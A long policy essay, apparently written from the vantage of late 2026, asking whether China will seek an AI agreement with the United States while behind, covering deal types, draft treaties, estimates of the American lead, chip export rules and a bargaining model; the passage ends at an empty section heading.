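# Will China Seek an AI Deal with the United States While It Is Behind?

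## What would count as China seeking an AI deal

American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and Chinese companies reach the same level some months later. Whether China will seek an AI agreement with the United States while it is behind became a practical question in the autumn of 2026. In September the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the technology. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump told reporters that they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when anyone would negotiate them.

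Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But forecasting whether China will seek an AI deal first requires defining the terms. An "AI deal" can be a telephone line or a treaty with inspectors, and a government can "seek" one by attending talks or by offering concessions.

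### The technology and the offices

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The lead is the number of months between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. Both sides compete above all for compute, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) defines as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory uses. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Ideas cross borders easily, but chips are physical objects that officials can count, withhold or inspect, so nearly every proposal for controlling AI starts with them.

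The United States already uses export controls to limit China's purchases of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and its remote access to such chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can get under licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in third countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A follower can also narrow the gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Washington regards unauthorised distillation as theft. In a memo described in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused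 Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

The Treasury has done much of the talking for the American side. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, worked on a line for AI emergencies in the meetings that prepared the September summit, and the White House announced the outcome (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Commerce Department runs the export controls. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent takes a harder line. Bessent's regular counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) gives his official role as China's lead on economic and trade affairs with the United States. The Chinese foreign ministry publishes readouts, which are a government's own summaries of its meetings.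 The Chinese commerce ministry responds to American chip rules, and in November it threatened countermeasures. The people who discuss AI therefore deal with tariffs, chips and minerals in their daily work, which makes it hard to tell an interest in AI safety from an interest in trade.

### Four inexpensive kinds of deal

The least demanding agreement is a dialogue, meaning regular official talks that bind neither side to anything. The September summit produced one, the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which covers the risks and benefits of AI. (Since that month, "super intelligence", or SI, has been the Trump administration's official name for AI.) Each side gives up some officials' time and can stop attending whenever it likes.

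An incident channel is an agreed line for warning the other government of a serious AI incident. The White House announced one together with the dialogue, and some commentators compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify a call, or what each side would have to tell the other. How much China would concede by agreeing to a channel depends on those details. It would concede nothing if nobody had to use the line, but a duty to report, say, that a Chinese company had lost control of a model would oblige Beijing to hand embarrassing and perhaps useful information to its main rival.

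A declared norm is a public commitment by both governments with no means of checking it. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on that with official talks about military AI more generally. After Shenzhen, Bessent described a much wider commitment, telling the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes and to keep AI from acting autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that in the Chinese account, Xi spoke only of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed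 out that the Chinese foreign ministry's readout named no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. If a norm has to be both shared and public, the two governments so far have only the vaguer Chinese wording in common.

Governments can also share methods for testing and securing models without limiting what anyone builds. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Singer (2026) had proposed much the same in May in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, comparing such tests to crash tests for cars before sale. Officials and company engineers could discuss, for instance, how to organise a "red team", a group that tries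 to make a model misbehave so that its developer can repair the weakness. A good test for a dangerous ability can closely resemble instructions for using it. Singer would exclude from the discussions the particular prompts that get models to disclose sensitive data, as well as specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could itself raise the risk.

American practice is still taking shape. In early December, the leading American companies promised the White House that they would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and set minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to *EUA* (2026), from the Brazilian outlet TNOnline.

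The ranking of agreements by how much they would require of each government is only rough. An incident channel that both governments used honestly would require more of them than a norm that neither could check.

### Two drafts of a verified limit

A verified limit, meaning a cap or pause on AI development that each side can check the other is keeping, would require giving up far more than any of these would. Two detailed drafts of such an agreement come from American research groups, not from either government.

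*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, and on-site inspectors from the United States and from China would each have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban would immediately rule out training runs like that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the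 limit.

A country could evade a cap on operations by hiding its computers, so most of the rules concern chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a cluster small enough to escape these rules would need at least about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

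Better algorithms would erode this protection. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, so a fixed cap would allow increasingly capable models. They would therefore also restrict research on such algorithms, and check compliance through whistleblowers, interviews with scientists and a list of permitted techniques.

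An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern all this. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. This would give the follower formal equality with the leader. The drafters admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist and that it gives up the American lead. They suggest working towards it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

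Plan A, the other draft, is a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Before the pause, they raise a common ceiling on capabilities together, at the same rate, and the resulting models are open to the whole world. Without the agreement, the scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030.

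Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains how two governments that expect each other to cheat could still agree. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres, then move them into "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other side may audit. The planners estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. They assume that China hides the remaining 1.5% and trains the most dangerous model it can, and they calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A pause on these terms would work only for a limited time. Gan reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that each side has less time to answer a secret advance as compute grows.

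Neither draft resolves the political problems. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A contains careful arrangements for monitoring each other's compute and, if necessary, destroying it, but almost none for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a promising discovery in 2031, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents threaten and bargain by phone until Xi gives way. A government about to expose its economy to its chief rival would want a better procedure. The treaty by Scher and colleagues at least has a rule for deadlock, under which the existing limits stand unless there is consensus to change them.

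The essay also doubts that a rising China would think it needed such an invasive deal. One of the scenario's authors replied that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the side that is ahead. Better drafting would not settle this disagreement, which is about how far behind China will be and whether its leaders will see it that way.

How a limit ends also matters, especially to a country that is behind and fears being kept there permanently. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, roughly the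 fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre.

### How to recognise seeking

For a forecast, China seeks a deal when it acts to bring one about and gives something up to do so. Signing an agreement is not enough, because a government can sign one it never sought. Outsiders cannot observe what Xi wants, but four observable things provide evidence about it.

Whether China sought a deal depends partly on who proposed it first. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had called for the 2026 AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If they were right, China accepted the talks but did not seek them. But the side that asks first looks needier, so each government has a reason to say that the other proposed the talks. A Chinese proposal would be stronger evidence if it were specific and if Beijing made it publicly,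 risking a refusal.

An offer is better evidence that China is seeking an AI deal if it would require China to give something up, such as by holding back a powerful model or opening a data centre to foreigners. In Shenzhen, China pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout cited in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but a pledge of that kind commits it to nothing. The hard case is what Singer calls "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax its export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer thinks Washington should refuse. Whether such an offer counts depends on whether the promised measures go beyond what China would do anyway. Shanghai AI Lab already runs its own evaluations for extreme risks, and if Beijing offered only more of the same, it would be seeking chips rather than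 an AI deal. Warm words about AI before the Miami summit could also have another motive, since China wants to halt the run of new export controls.

Another test is whether China will accept checks on its compliance. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a state's security. American inspectors in Chinese data centres would learn a lot about what China has and how it uses it. If Beijing agreed to such visits, even in principle, that would be strong evidence that it was seeking a deal. A refusal would be weaker evidence that it was not, because a government may want a limit and still fear the inspectors. The test doesn't apply to a dialogue or a declared norm, where there is nothing to inspect.

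The last thing to watch is the delegation. Serious negotiation about frontier AI needs people who understand the models and can commit their government. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Americans brought technical experts, and the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted the export controls lifted. He Lifeng has the rank to negotiate, but his brief is trade. Scientists without a mandate could exchange testing methods but could not agree to a cap.

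What China must do to meet these tests depends on the kind of deal. Suppose that in Miami Xi proposes holding the Super Intelligence Dialogue every three months and promises to send senior officials and scientists from China's leading laboratories. China would then be seeking a deal in the sense of a dialogue, because it made the proposal and chose people who could carry it out. It would not be seeking a verified limit, because it offered no cap on training, no register of chips and no access for inspectors.

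## Measuring the American lead and what each side believes about it

How much China would give up for a deal depends partly on how far behind it is and how far behind its leaders expect to stay. The most common estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. On its Capabilities Index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

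### Turning test scores into months

A benchmark is a set of test problems for AI models. Companies run their models on different benchmarks, some much harder than others, so Epoch has to put the results on one scale. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that it does this with item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, and each model has a capability C. In the standard version of the method, the expected score is

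1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best predict the recorded scores. A model's estimated capability, C, is its position on the index.

For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last time that the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. On 1 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese models scored about 145. American models had passed that level on 16 April, when OpenAI released o3, which scored about 147, so the gap was seven and a half months. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

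These figures are less exact than they look. The American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point represents a little less than a month of progress. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model. Scaling01 calculated a preliminary index score of 155.5 for it, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2, a range equal to almost four months of progress at the American rate.

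The lead can also be measured in two ways. The backward-looking gap, which Epoch reports, is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. This second gap matters more to a government deciding whether to wait, but it is a forecast. For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of about five months. In the same analysis, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line and projected that China would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model. The trend lines of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies reduced that to a little under nine months.

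The choice of benchmark changes the answer even more. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind. Scaling01 points out that 58% of that index consists of short coding problems and tests of models working as agents, which Kimi K3 was especially good at. In Moonshot's own announcement, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, but none of the 35 tested cyberattacks or biology, and none was a serious test of mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, Kimi K3 did worse than an OpenAI model seven months older. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire cites a joint assessment by the American and British governments that put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Those capabilities are more relevant to a deal about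 dangerous models than web design, where Kimi K3 came first.

The gap on a single date is also an unreliable guide to the trend. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, after several American companies had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Extending the July trend lines would have put Moonshot ahead of Anthropic on that index in February 2027. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Artificial Analysis had since changed its mix of tests, which lowered the Chinese scores slightly, so the two sets of rankings are not quite comparable. Converting the 18-point difference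 into months also requires knowing when an American model would first have scored 47 on the new tests.

The better evidence suggests that the gap narrowed in early 2026 and has probably stopped narrowing. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading Chinese models performed like American ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reported. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a rough guide to the Chinese lag. But the average difference in score was eight points, which usually takes the frontier seven months to gain. The two figures are consistent if American models were improving unusually fast, because faster progress by the leader can shrink the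 lag in months even while the difference in capability grows.

More recently, Epoch put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware. Claude Fable 5.2 has since raised the frontier again. Seven months remains a reasonable estimate of the American lead in publicly released models as of December 2026, though it is more likely too low than too high.

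### Why the lead is not longer

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to explain the gap by starting from compute. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk's account of its reasoning, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Past capability gains from compute suggest that this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves an American lead of about 6.5 months, close to what the benchmarks show.

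Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute, so what counts is the number of doublings. Sixteen times is four doublings, which makes each one worth about 3.25 months:

expected lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* uses the same arithmetic when it likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Four times is two doublings, or 6.5 months. By this arithmetic, even a large error in the compute ratio changes the expected lead only modestly. The lead would be about 10 months if the Americans really had 8 times as much compute, and about 16 months if they had 32 times as much.

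The conversion from compute to months is weaker because it assumes that Chinese and American laboratories get equally good results from the same chips. Some people argue that scarcity has made Chinese laboratories more efficient. ChinaTalk doubts this, citing the Epoch researcher Anson Ho, who sees little reason why laboratories with fewer chips should discover better methods faster. Laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, and American companies can adopt Chinese inventions too. Comparing only the best models may also hide part of the shortage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect individual training runs less than they affect a whole ecosystem. A company with few chips can still concentrate them on one strong model, leaving fewer for experiments and for serving customers.

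The estimate for distillation is the least certain, though there are good reasons to think the effect is large. According to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model improves by attempting problems and being rewarded for solving them. A follower that trains on the resulting answers avoids much of that computation. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the Chinese lag could almost double without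 distillation, which agrees with IFP's estimate.

But distillation is easier when a small model learns from a much better one from the same company than when a frontier model tries to match its rivals. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that data from frontier models gives a new reasoning model a useful start, but denies that distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined an earlier disclosure by Anthropic and found that the effects were probably very mixed and that DeepSeek's use of Claude was quite small. Message counts measure how hard a company tried and are weak evidence of how much its models improved.

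Followers have other ways to benefit from a leader's work. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite having little public information. Chinese companies can also wait for training data to get cheaper, hire people who know how a method works, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another, and suspects that it is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months in total. IFP's figure may therefore be about right for everything China gains from following, but too high for distillation alone.

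The last correction is for the time companies use models internally before releasing them. Epoch dates models by their public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often use their strongest models internally for months first, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this, which is the author's personal estimate. Anthropic's employees had a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, so two months is plausible, but one example can't establish an average. With this correction, the American lead is about nine months when comparing the best models inside each country's laboratories, though that figure could easily be off by two or three months either way.

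### What is moving the gap in late 2026

The American rules of 16 November target the compute side of this calculation by restricting the rental of advanced American chips in third countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how such rentals became possible. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned exports of these chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify that renting them to such a company also counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became among the largest importers of American AI chips. Renting is now China's biggest source of American compute, according to 80,000 Hours, which expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of all Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending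 their training data to the rented servers over the internet could have taken months.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the limit by splitting its order between them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers foreigners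 who use the chips to train models for Chinese companies. Most shipments of advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now need a licence as well.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, or until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The full effect on Chinese models will come later still, because the models now appearing used compute rented before the rule. The size of that effect depends on enforcement. If Chinese companies lost half their compute, the formula above would add about three months to the expected lead, but they may lose much less. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia and Malaysia began requiring export permits, which suggests that pressure works where governments apply it.

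The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise companies that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The department's announcement also describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. It also means that Bessent's Treasury is talking to Beijing about AI while cutting off its compute.

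To stop distillation, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be harvesting it. Anthropic thinks its early measures reduced the data that distillers collected by 90–99%. OpenAI reported that its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its defences. Resellers in China already provide access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and the replies as training data. ChinaTalk also points out that when a model works as a programmer, its customer has to see the files it edits and the tests it runs, and a rival can learn from those actions without the reasoning behind them.

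Some Chinese companies already seem to be struggling. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and operates abroad as Z.ai, has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with new defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware, which relays both reports, suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, but does not explain how it got that number. Any measure based on release dates would count the whole of a delay as lag, even if the model had performed well in the laboratory months earlier. Anthropic argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes in its chip rules and stopped distillation. The lower figure is close to IFP's 13 months, but reaching the upper one would also require the difference in compute to grow. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies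 it recommends.

### What each side believes

Governments bargain based on what they believe about the lead. A Chinese leader who expects to catch up next year has less reason to make concessions than one who expects to fall further behind, even if both accept Epoch's average for the lead.

American officials have usually described a short lead. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, said in 2025 that the United States was "maybe three to six months ahead", according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. He later said six to nine months, and concluded that every month counted. These estimates are close to the measured lead. The fear that China is about to overtake the United States goes well beyond what the measurements show. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, found on a visit to Washington that nobody could say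 how long a lead would be enough. Some of the loudest claims come from people with a commercial interest. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who warned that China was "nanoseconds behind", was arguing for the freedom to sell more chips there.

Chinese commentary often presents the gap as closing. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a September essay on AI and world order, argues that the gap "keeps narrowing". Zhou cites Kimi K3's high place on the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V4 Pro's coding scores and GLM-5.3's win over American models on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. These are results from particular tests at particular moments, and Kimi K3 had already dropped to ninth by the time the essay appeared. Global Times (2026), a state newspaper, reported in November that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in the ratings of Arena, a site where users vote between models'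 answers. That figure was from March, and models that are close in users' votes can still differ widely on difficult work.

Zhou also argues that electricity has replaced chips as the main constraint on AI. This belief could matter more than any ranking, because China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and its position would improve with time if Zhou were right. Qian replies that electricity is of little use without advanced chips and memory, and that China is far behind in both. IFP's decomposition supports Qian, as does the memory shortage at Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026 and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

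People closer to the industry are less confident than the commentary. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told the company's AI division to stop distilling other firms' models. According to Chinese press reports cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reasoned that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with Washington. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it learned to do original work. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* describes a similar mood among leading Chinese researchers, who blame shortages of chips and compute. Even the Global Times article quotes a Chinese analyst, Chen Jing, who grants the United States the advantage in advanced chips, foundation models and capital. Xi has access to the pessimistic view,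 but nobody outside the leadership knows which of these views reach him.

Beijing may also care less about the frontier than Washington does. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that a lack of resources and the government's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. The policy analyst Kyle Chan, who told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese models were several months or more behind, pointed to the "AI Plus" programme to put AI to work in factories, hospitals, schools and government. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress, likewise contrasts the American bet on models that need enormous compute with a Chinese strategy of open models that support industry. Chinese developers also compete on price. In September, DeepSeek charged $3.96 for an amount of text that cost $20 from Claude Opus 5.5.

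Success in these other races is harder to measure and easy to exaggerate. Qian complains that observers often mistake Chinese plans for achievements, and that most of these advantages do little to improve frontier models. Despite their popularity, the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But Beijing has shown that it will accept slower progress at the frontier for another goal. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off buying to protect the country's own chipmakers.

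## Working out what the leader gains by bargaining early

A lead of about seven months gives the United States something to bargain with, and several American officials and writers think it should bargain before the lead shrinks. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The further ahead a country is in frontier AI, the better the terms it can get.
2. The American lead will shrink.
3. So the United States can get better terms now than it could later.

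The conclusion is only about terms. China might refuse them, or accept them and reopen them once it had caught up.

### Versions of the argument

On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the two countries could talk about AI "because we are in the lead", and that he doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. It would contain American best practices and values, and Washington would then "roll those out to the world" (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On this view, bargaining early gives the leader a chance to write the standards. But Bessent offered no evidence that China had agreed to talk because of the American lead, and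 any Treasury secretary would like to present talks as a result of American strength. By 10 November, he was describing a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity" in a speech covered by *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, makes the case at more length in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. In Beijing he met party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists, who complained about export controls, limits on remote access to compute and the blacklisting of Chinese companies, then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. Beall concludes that American pressure is working. He would tighten the export controls further and cooperate only on the risks of AI being used as a weapon or escaping human control. He writes that the official talks in Geneva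 in May 2024 produced nothing because Washington had no leverage then.

That explanation is doubtful, because Epoch AI's 14-month peak in the American lead came in the same month, and the main export controls on chips were already in force. If bargaining power depended only on the size of the lead, Geneva should have been the best opportunity so far. By 2026 the technology had changed. Beall himself points to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unpatched weaknesses in every major operating system. Chinese officials may have become more willing to talk because AI had become visibly dangerous, as it would have whichever country was ahead.

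China Books Review's *Before parity*, written a month before the May summit, recommends "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation". It cites an estimate by Anthropic's founder that Chinese and open-source developers could match Mythos within six to 12 months, which leaves Washington a short time to shape the rules. In exchange for Chinese restraint, the United States could let selected Chinese companies use Mythos to find flaws in their own software, with Anthropic's engineers running the tests. The essay also proposes giving everyone time to repair their defences whenever a model passes an agreed capability threshold. But from its reading of the history of nuclear weapons, it doubts that the two countries can have a credible conversation about controlling AI until China has comparable capabilities. It therefore supports early bargaining over norms but offers little hope of an early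 verified limit.

*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade in China Focus, starts from a theory of economic pressure by William Norris of Texas A&M University. In Norris's theory, pressure works if the target needs the product more than the seller needs the sale, cannot buy it elsewhere, and can accept what the seller demands. Andrade argues that a decade of American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions. China could not accept the demand it saw behind them, indefinite American dominance of advanced technology.

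Andrade thinks AI safety is more promising because only about two dozen organisations work at the frontier and both countries would suffer from a catastrophic failure. This opportunity would close as Chinese companies sell their models in more countries and powerful open-weight models spread, so it doesn't depend on an American lead. Norris's condition that demands be ones the other side can accept is also a reason for Bessent and Beall to be cautious. A lead might persuade China to set up an incident channel, but it is much less likely to persuade China to accept second place permanently.

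Brundage and Werner (2025) made an earlier version of the argument in *America First Meets Safety First*, urging Washington to negotiate before Beijing mobilised its industry for AI. They thought export controls had slowed China but could only delay it in getting very powerful AI. They also warned that if the United States pressed its advantage too hard, Chinese leaders might come to see American AI as a threat to the party's rule. China could then build a data centre of five or ten gigawatts much faster than the United States could, or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan.

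### Dividing a stake of 100

A simple model from the study of war shows how much a lead could be worth. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both would avoid the losses of war by agreeing on its likely result beforehand. The same reasoning applies to an AI race.

Suppose that the leader and the follower are dividing a stake worth 100, which stands for the wealth and influence that advanced AI will bring. They can agree on a split or race for the whole. Racing costs each of them 10, in money and in danger. If they race now, the leader wins with a probability of 0.8, so racing is worth

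leader: 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70

follower: 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10

The leader will reject any share below 70. The follower will reject anything below 10, so the leader can get at most 90. Any split that gives the leader between 70 and 90 is better for both than racing, and the midpoint is 80.

At parity, each side wins with probability 0.5, so racing is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each. The acceptable range for the leader's share falls to 40–60, with a midpoint of 50. A leader that waits for parity before bargaining therefore gets 30 less than it would have by bargaining early.

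In general, the range runs from the leader's chance of winning minus its own cost of racing to that chance plus the follower's cost. Its width is the sum of the two costs, which is 20 at both dates. The lead changes how the two countries divide the stake, but it doesn't make a deal more valuable to them jointly. At the midpoint, each side gains 10 compared with racing, whether the leader is far ahead or the two are level.

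The range of deals both governments would accept can disappear if they disagree about who would win. In Fearon's example, two rivals who are both certain of victory each demand so much that no split can satisfy both. Here, a leader that puts its chance of winning at 0.8 will insist on 70, which leaves 30 for the follower. The follower will accept 30 only if it puts its own chance at 0.4 or less. Beijing could easily put it higher if it believed the commentary about a closing gap.

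The fall from 0.8 to 0.5 also needs explaining. A government that expects its rival to catch up should already have included this in its estimated chance of winning, and should lower the estimate only if the rival does better than expected. The example makes sense if racing means an all-out sprint that the leader could start today with good odds or later with worse ones. If American companies are already going as fast as they can, a predictable narrowing of the gap is not in itself a reason to hurry.

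### Why the terms may not last

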